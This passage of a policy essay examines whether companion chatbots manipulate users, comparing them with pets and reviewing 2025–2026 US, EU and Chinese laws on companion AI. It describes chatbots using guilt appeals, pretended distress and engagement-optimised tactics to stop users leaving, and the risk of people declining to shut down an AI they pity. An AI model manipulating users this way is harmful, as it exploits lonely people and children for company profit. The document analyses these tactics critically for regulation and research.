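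### Whether the companion has anything at stake

People who feel guilty about neglecting a dog are responding to real suffering, even if John Archer is right that pets are social parasites. If a chatbot has no feelings, an appeal designed to make its user feel guilty about leaving is clearly trickery.

Sparrow argues that a pet's needs are part of what makes the relationship valuable. Nobody can be kind to something that can't be better or worse off. A machine without needs at least lets its owner go on holiday without hurting anyone. Designers who make a chatbot act lonely remove that advantage by giving the user the burden of caring for it. Unlike care for a dog, this care benefits nobody except perhaps the company.

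All this would change if an AI had interests of its own, meaning things could go well or badly for it. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI has or could have interests. Sparrow says his argument would no longer apply if robots acquired real personalities, and that there would then presumably be nothing wrong with loving one. A chatbot that said it was lonely might then be telling the truth, and its user might have a reason to stay.

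But even if an AI had real interests, they would not excuse everything. A lonely person who threatens suicide to stop a partner from leaving is still applying terrible pressure. The company would also bear more responsibility, because it would have created a being that suffers when customers log off, and could erase that being when they stop paying. And an AI's statements about its feelings would be poor evidence of what it feels if its makers had trained it to say such things to keep people talking.

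Some philosophers think that what robots are owed depends on how people relate to them, as *Social Robots and Society* explains. This view awkwardly implies that a company could create moral obligations by making a companion AI lovable enough. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a related danger, the "empathic shutdown problem", in which people might refuse to switch off an AI they believed was dangerous because they felt sorry for it. The paper recommends that companions avoid expressing fear or suffering by default. It allows possible exceptions when designers genuinely believe that their AI has moral status, or when an AI pet can help its owner only by needing care and the benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

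### The company behind the companion

Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, makes the most favourable comparison between robots and animals. In *The New Breed* (2021), she argues that we should compare robots with animals instead of people. Humans have used animals for work, transport and company because animals can do things that humans can't. Darling expects robots to be similarly useful, and thinks a bond with a robot can add to human relationships without replacing them. According to Lancaster University's summary of his argument, Mark Coeckelbergh likewise compares bonds with robots to those that children form with teddy bears and adults form with pets.

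The comparison with dogs is a good corrective to Sparrow because it shows that a relationship can be limited and still be worth having. People who love their dogs have not mistaken them for humans. The comparison doesn't address his point that dogs have feelings and robots don't. But it suggests that the danger may lie elsewhere, and Darling herself worries that companies could exploit people's affection for their robots.

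Unlike a dog, a chatbot usually has a company behind it that profits when someone loves it. That company can change the chatbot's personality, raise its price or withdraw it. It may also have written the rules for what the chatbot says, although the relationship seems to the user to involve only the chatbot and themselves. When the chatbot asks its user to stay, the request may also be a sales message. Most people would feel differently about a friend's invitations if they learned the friend earned a commission on every visit.

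People also profit from affection for dogs, so profit alone doesn't distinguish selling chatbots from selling dogs. Breeders select puppies that buyers find very appealing, and attached owners will pay a great deal for food, insurance and surgery. Some breeders do worse than most chatbot companies, because they breed dogs with flat faces that charm buyers but make it hard for the dogs to breathe.

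Unlike a dog breeder, a chatbot company keeps control of the companion after the sale. A breeder can't make a dog act sadder when sales are down, or take it back when the owner stops paying. A dog owner can also change vets and keep the dog, but a chatbot's user often can't leave the company without losing the companion, which gives the company much more power over the user. A robot that works without the internet, or a chatbot that runs on the user's own computer, would be closer to a dog in this respect.

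The incentive also varies between companies. Flourish, the only app in De Freitas's audit with no manipulative farewells, belonged to a public benefit corporation. It was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras, according to De Freitas and colleagues' working paper on the audit. That may explain the difference, but one app is too few to tell.

### Four cases

The table applies these criteria to four ways of eliciting affection or care. It assumes that the robot and the chatbot have no feelings.

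| Case | Does it mislead? | Is the influence hidden? | Does it apply pressure? | Does the companion benefit from care? | Does a company profit and keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog raises its eyebrows | Sometimes | Mostly | Slightly | Yes | No |
| A robot returns its owner's gaze | Only about affection | Mostly | Hardly | No | Often |
| A chatbot says it missed its user | Yes, unless the user takes it as fiction | Its purpose may be | Slightly | No | Usually |
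| A chatbot uses guilt to stop its user leaving | Yes, unless the user takes it as fiction | Hardly | Strongly | No | Usually |

A dog's eyebrow movement is the easiest case to excuse, because the dog has no plan and the care it receives is good for it. Its influence is mostly hidden, though. Owners may see sadness in what is only a movement, and few notice the effect on their own behaviour. If hidden influence were enough for manipulation, the eyebrow movement would be more manipulative than a blatant guilt trip, which is a good reason not to use hidden influence as the only test.

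If a robot looks at its owner when its sensors detect them, its gaze accurately shows that it has registered their presence. The gaze may also suggest affection that isn't there, as a doll's smile does. Most owners can enjoy that as make-believe, so the gaze seems acceptable on its own. It would be harder to defend if the company made the robot gaze longingly at its owner whenever their subscription was about to expire.

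The criteria conflict most over a chatbot that says it missed its user. Krueger and Roberts argue that imagining what an AI does while we are away is part of the fiction. In a role-play that the user has chosen, "I missed you" is no more a lie than a line in a play. Outside role-play, it is usually false, even if AI can have feelings, because a typical chatbot doesn't think about a user between messages. The greeting is fairly harmless when someone has opened the app of their own accord. When a company sends it as a notification to people who have stopped using the app, it is an advertisement disguised as a message from a friend. A chatbot could greet users just as warmly with "Welcome back" without misleading them.

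Almost every criterion counts against the guilt appeal. It encourages an emotion that doesn't fit the facts, it puts pressure on someone who has just said what they want to do, and any benefit goes to the company. Only the hidden-influence account doesn't clearly count against it, because the tactic is so obvious. Guilt appeals kept people in De Freitas's experiment for less time than hints of something more to say, but that doesn't excuse them, since a clumsy attempt at manipulation is still an attempt. A guilt appeal is easier to defend as part of a game when users have asked for a clingy character, but the game should stop when they step out of it to say goodnight.

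De Freitas would similarly keep a companion's availability, empathy and validation, and remove guilt appeals, pretended distress when users leave, and abrupt updates. He suggests asking whether a feature supports the user or makes it harder to leave. This test works well for a companion's responses to goodbyes, but it is less helpful for "I missed you" notifications, which reach people who have already left.

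## Rules for systems that elicit attachment

The new laws on companion AI regulate features that encourage or exploit attachment, such as memory of past conversations or claims to have feelings. Few are meant to prevent attachment itself. The strictest laws protect only children, so an adult whose chatbot begs her not to log off has much less protection than a 15-year-old using the same app.

American states have passed most of the laws on AI companions. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 that existed by September 2026, including California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). Two of the 12 states, California and New York, have since added stricter laws for minors. California's is SB 1119, known as Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), and New York's is S9051B (New York State Senate, *Prohibition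 on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026). The European Union has a general ban on manipulative AI, but its first specific rules for companions are still a draft law (European Commission, *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*).

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law and Hawaii's law | In force | All users, with extra duties to minors in Hawaii |
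| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | All users, with extra duties to known minors |
| Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington | Passed, start in 2027 | All users, with extra duties to minors except in Rhode Island |
| New York's S9051B | Signed 28 October 2026, starts 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone not shown to be an adult |
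| California's Adam's Law | Signed 10 September 2026, most duties start 1 July 2027 | Minors |
| EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Has applied since February 2025 | Everyone |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | All users |

### Disclosure

SB 243 requires a company to give clear notice that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is artificial and repeat the notice at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. All 12 state laws require some form of disclosure. Tobey and colleagues report that Washington's law also requires companies to stop chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user.

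These rules are meant for people who mistake a program for a person, but few users of companion apps make that mistake. Someone who has chosen her Replika's name and face knows it is a program, so SB 243's general notice may never apply to her, and she can still become attached to it.

A notice would be more useful if it gave people new information. A company could explain, for example, that "I missed you" is an automatic message to anyone who hasn't opened the app for three days. SB 243 does not require this kind of explanation.

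A tester can easily check whether a company gives the required notices by opening an account, seeing when the notices appear, and asking the chatbot, both in and out of role-play, whether it is human. Finding out whether the notices affect anyone would take an experiment that compares users who see them with users who don't.

### Simulated feelings

New York's new law has the broadest ban on simulated feelings. From January, companies may not let a chatbot suggest to a minor that it is alive or has human emotions. The chatbot also may not imply a personal relationship, flatter the minor, offer "personal opinions" or ask about the minor's emotions unprompted. The ban applies even when the chatbot is playing a fictional character.

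Adam's Law has a similar list but requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent the behaviour. The list includes claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

The European proposal focuses more on the effect on the child. It would prohibit features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

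Roeingh gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. When the child feels misunderstood, it encourages them to come back and talk. Each message seems harmless, but over months the child may rely more on the companion and less on people. Banning specific sentences might not prevent this pattern if a company found other ways to produce it.

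New York's rule is easier to test. Someone could hold scripted conversations from a child's account and count the forbidden statements, much as De Freitas's team did with farewells. But people would disagree about which statements to count. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, in which "I'm proud of you for telling me that" could be encouragement or illegal flattery. The law applies to features that produce such replies "at any point", so even one reply might be a violation, with a penalty of up to $25,000. In California, a company could defend itself by showing that it had taken sensible precautions.

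Testing whether a chatbot tends to create dependence would take months. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar experiment by assigning adults to warmer or colder chatbots, but it would be hard to justify giving children a version that researchers expected to make them dependent. Regulators will probably have to look for warning signs instead, such as a chatbot that presents itself as irreplaceable.

### Farewell appeals

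New York's ban on "emotional appeals" to minors clearly covers a chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you". This seems deliberate, since, according to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users leave. Adam's Law covers discouraging a child from taking breaks and suggesting that they need to return often. It also covers asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, which would apply to a companion that starts arguments and charges for the messages needed to make up.

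The tactic that kept people longest in De Freitas's experiment, having the chatbot offer "to say one more thing", is harder to prohibit because it involves no claim to have feelings and no obvious emotional appeal. In California it might count as discouraging a break, but it doesn't clearly fit anything on New York's list. New York prohibits replies that maximise engagement only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

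Adults rely mostly on general laws. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three further conditions hold. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

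Eighty extra seconds of conversation is not significant harm, while years of guilt appeals to a lonely man might be, though it would be hard to prove how much of his isolation they had caused. In a report for the European Policy Centre, Goutbeek (2026) argues that existing EU law is insufficient for AI companions and makes three proposals for the planned Digital Fairness Act. In *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, Galissaire (2026) expects the Digital Fairness Act to cover many of the same design practices as the KIDS Act.

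American consumer law may also protect adults. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companies to let users of emotional companions leave without obstruction, and to end the session promptly when a user asked to stop.

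Rules on farewells are probably the easiest to test, because De Freitas's audit provides a method. Regulators could send goodbyes from accounts registered to children and adults, and have two people classify the replies independently. The accounts should include some that are several months old, since a companion may respond differently to a user it has a long history with.

### Memory

Suppose a 14-year-old tells her AI companion her dog's name and says that she has been thinking about suicide. She may feel that it knows her if it asks about the dog by name the next day. But if it has forgotten that she mentioned suicide, it may miss the significance of something else she says.

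The KIDS Act would prohibit companions and general chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations by default. Roeingh reports that the Commission is worried about systems that collect sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. The Act's restriction would also weaken the sense of a continuing relationship. But it has an exception for information needed for safety, so a companion could take a minor's earlier disclosure of danger into account without reusing other personal details.

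Adam's Law has a similar exception. It requires memory to be off by default for children, and only a parent can turn it on. Users aged 16 or over can continue a stored conversation, as long as the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them.

New York's law has no such exception. A chatbot may not use information about a minor's health, wellbeing or personal life if the minor provided it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. Brinsa explains that the chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier disclosure to warn the child. The law also doesn't define "session", so the same problem might arise if the child closed the app and reopened it five minutes later.

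The *Youth AI Privacy Act*, proposed by the American senator Edward Markey, would set another time limit by allowing chatbots to use only recently collected data to personalise their responses to minors. A time limit is simpler to apply than a judgement about what matters for safety, but it could stop a chatbot from using older information that is still important, such as a child's allergy.

A safety exception has difficulties too. "How are you feeling after last night?" is a sensible question to ask someone who has mentioned suicide, but a close friend would ask it too. The companion can hardly check on the girl without showing that it remembers her. The company also has to decide which disclosures to keep. Suicidal thoughts qualify, but loneliness might too, and a company that interpreted the exception broadly could keep nearly everything a troubled child said. One solution would be to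 store safety information separately and use it only when a new message suggests danger.

To test the European rule, someone could create an account for a fictional child, mention a dog and suicidal thoughts, and return the next day. The chatbot should not bring up the dog. But if the child wrote "I won't be around much longer", it should treat the message as more serious than it would from a new user. A chatbot that did this might violate New York's rule.

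It is unclear how much any of these rules would weaken attachment. Memory made little difference to enjoyment in Kirk's month-long trial of adults, but the effect on a child over a year could be larger.

### Minors

Rules for minors work only if companies know who is a minor. Adam's Law requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that phones will pass the user's age bracket to the app. For people who use a website, companies will probably need other methods, such as estimating age from a photo of the user's face or checking identity documents. California's proposed regulations would not let companies simply accept a user's word about their age.

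New York also treats users as minors until a company has established otherwise. Companies must offer at least one method of checking age that doesn't require a government ID or that lets users stay anonymous, and must delete the information after the check. To test these systems, regulators would need to know how often the systems mistake children for adults and adults for children.

By default, Adam's Law will limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and will turn off push notifications. Only parents can change these limits, which stay in place if no parent has linked an account. These defaults matter because parents often don't know what their children are doing. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 970 French minors and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI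 at least weekly, while the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Of the children that age who used AI, 14% confided in it.

The KIDS Act would restrict children under 15 from opening social media accounts on their own, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots. A European Parliament committee had wanted a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agreed, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. Connecticut's law comes closer to a ban, prohibiting a company from offering a companion to minors if the company can reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. Because language models can produce so many kinds of interaction, some companies may exclude minors altogether.

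In California, Adam's Law removes SB 243's extra duties to minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until July. For those six months, companies may owe minors less than they do now, although the general rules on disclosure and suicide would still apply.

In California, companies that let children use their chatbots must have an independent audit by 2029, but those with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Large general assistants will therefore probably have audits years before most dedicated companion apps do. Most of the apps that De Freitas's team found using manipulative farewells are probably small enough to qualify for the exemption.

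### Crisis response

All 12 state laws require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Under SB 243, a company without a procedure for this may not let a companion chatbot talk to users. These rules would matter even if nobody became attached to chatbots, but they matter more for companions because people confide in them.

Some laws require more than a referral. Oregon's law requires further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a helpline number. Under Adam's Law, if a company decides that a child is in credible and imminent danger, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to contact a crisis line. It should not notify the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm, which protects children with violent parents.

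From July 2027, companies in California must also report how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. That number will be hard to interpret, because it could rise if a chatbot got better at recognising distress, if its users became more distressed, or if it gave out helpline numbers in response to harmless remarks, such as a user calling a film depressing.

It would be better to test chatbots with scripted conversations that include both real warning signs and harmless remarks, with some of the warning signs coming after the first message. A bill before the U.S. Congress contains a finding that chatbots' safeguards weaken in long conversations, which users of companion chatbots often have. A chatbot that passes a five-minute test could still fail a user after hours of conversation.

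### Changes and shutdowns

SB 243, Adam's Law and S9051B don't specifically require companies to warn users before changing a companion's personality or shutting it down. Adam's Law does require a new risk assessment before a major update. The assessment might cover severe emotional harm to children, but it doesn't guarantee them notice or a chance to say goodbye. China's draft would have required companies to give notice before withdrawing a feature.

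The new rules may themselves cause the kind of loss that De Freitas and his colleagues studied, as China's did in July. On 1 January, a teenager's AI companion in New York may have to stop claiming to care about them and forget most of what they have told it. A transition period could have softened this, but companies will have had only about two months to prepare.

Rules requiring companies to give notice before they change an AI system would be simple to enforce. A regulator could check whether a company had announced the change in advance, let users save their conversations and kept the old version available for a while. De Freitas's experiment with imagined updates suggests that these measures may ease users' sense of loss without preventing it.

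Designers could also make it easier for a user to end the relationship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes a Replika user who feared that his companion would be alone forever, or cease to exist, if he could no longer talk to her. The paper points to a gentler precedent in some Tamagotchis, which grew up, found a partner and left if their owners looked after them well. A companion's story could similarly end happily, so that leaving it didn't seem like abandoning it. Some users would still be upset, and a company that sold subscriptions would have little reason to offer such an ending.

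### Design norms and company policies

De Freitas would remove guilt appeals but keep comforting features, and suggests that auditors ask whether a feature engages the user's attachment system or their caregiving system. That question would help with farewells, because it separates "I'm here if you need me" from "I'll be lonely without you". But comforting features can cause trouble too, since a companion that is always available and always agrees might displace other people even if it never seems to need anything.

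*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends looking at the causes of harmful behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The causes it discusses include commercial incentives, short product cycles and training for the wrong goals. XiaoIce's developers, for example, explicitly optimised it for engagement. If a company rewards a model for keeping people talking and then blocks particular sentences, the model may find other ways to keep them talking. Roeingh notes that the main rules for companions in the KIDS Act do not expressly cover training, where much of this behaviour may begin.

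Some developers of general assistants have published policies on emotional reliance. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. This standard is sensible for adults, but in New York it might be illegal for Claude to show a minor that it cares.

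OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. It looks for signs that someone has become exclusively attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment, or more than a million people at the time. The estimate depends on what people reveal in their conversations, so it could miss someone who had stopped seeing friends but never mentioned it to ChatGPT.

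Companies can change such policies whenever they like, and outsiders can't easily check how well companies follow them. Independent tests would help. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report by the European consumer organisation with students at Sciences Po, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI to look for gaps in EU law. Such tests can find bad behaviour without a company's cooperation, but they can't show why it happens.

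### Objections

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, opposes age checks for all users, legal time limits and what it calls the "addiction" narrative. It favors a system that flags children's accounts, along with parental controls and more research.

The objection about addiction is partly right, since Impram and Szabo's team found that the evidence did not establish a distinct addiction to chatbots. But lawmakers can prohibit guilt appeals without believing in such an addiction, because these appeals are objectionable even if they only waste a child's evening.

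Age checks are a more serious problem for adults. A housebound widower in New York who doesn't want to upload a photograph or an identity document may get the children's version, with no expressions of affection and very little memory. He would lose some comfort because of a law meant to protect children. How much the law harms him depends on how convenient and private the checks are.

Isolated teenagers could lose comfort too. A gay teenager with hostile parents may have nobody else to talk to, and in California those parents could turn off the chatbot if the teenager is under 16. Adam's Law does allow chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A chatbot can also respond sympathetically without claiming to love the user, though nobody seems to have tested whether this comforts teenagers as much.

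Businesses object that New York's law covers far more than companions. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* criticised an earlier version for including tutoring, language-learning and accessibility tools. The final law exempts some specialised tools, but only if they can't respond on other subjects. A maths tutor that will also chat about a bad day at school may not qualify. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, also says the vague wording raises free-speech problems under the First Amendment, an issue courts may have to decide.

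The European proposal is vague in a different way. A companion that comforts a lonely child is doing what the child wants, and Roeingh points out that nobody has established when this comfort becomes dependence, which may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the proposal but asks for clearly defined protections and independent checks. Banning specific tactics, such as pretending to be hurt when a child leaves, would give companies a clearer rule than asking them to predict dependence, though it would miss some harms that develop more slowly.

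### Companion robots and pet law

Most of these laws would not apply to a robot that behaves like a dog. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system with a natural-language interface that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. New York's law also requires a natural-language interface. Lovot can sustain a relationship but doesn't use language, and Jennie only plays recorded puppy sounds. A company could therefore sell a child a robot that whimpers whenever the child puts it down, even though a chatbot that wrote "please don't go" to the same child would be illegal.

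Talking robots such as ElliQ and Curio's stuffed animals probably count as companion chatbots under California's SB 243. The law exempts stand-alone voice assistants, but not those that sustain relationships or are likely to provoke an emotional response. The EU's ban on manipulation applies to AI systems of any form, so it could also cover a robot that only whimpers, if someone could show that the whimpering was manipulative and likely to cause significant harm.

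Pet law is only a limited model for these rules, because much of it protects animals from people. In England and Wales, for example, the Animal Welfare Act 2006 requires owners to meet their animals' needs. Owners have no such duty to a robot without feelings.

The rules for dog sellers are more relevant. In California, someone who buys a puppy from a breeder and soon finds that it is seriously ill can return it for a refund, exchange it for another, or keep it and claim reasonable vet's bills of up to 150% of the purchase price. The last option is valuable to someone who already loves the puppy and doesn't want a different one.

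A refund may be just as inadequate for someone whose companion robot or chatbot has stopped working. A comparable rule could require the company to repair the robot, restore the earlier version of the chatbot or let the user move its memories elsewhere. Sony still repairs Aibos in Japan, but a smaller company might go bankrupt and leave nobody to do the repairs. Owners would be better protected if companies had to set aside money for this, or release the software when they closed.
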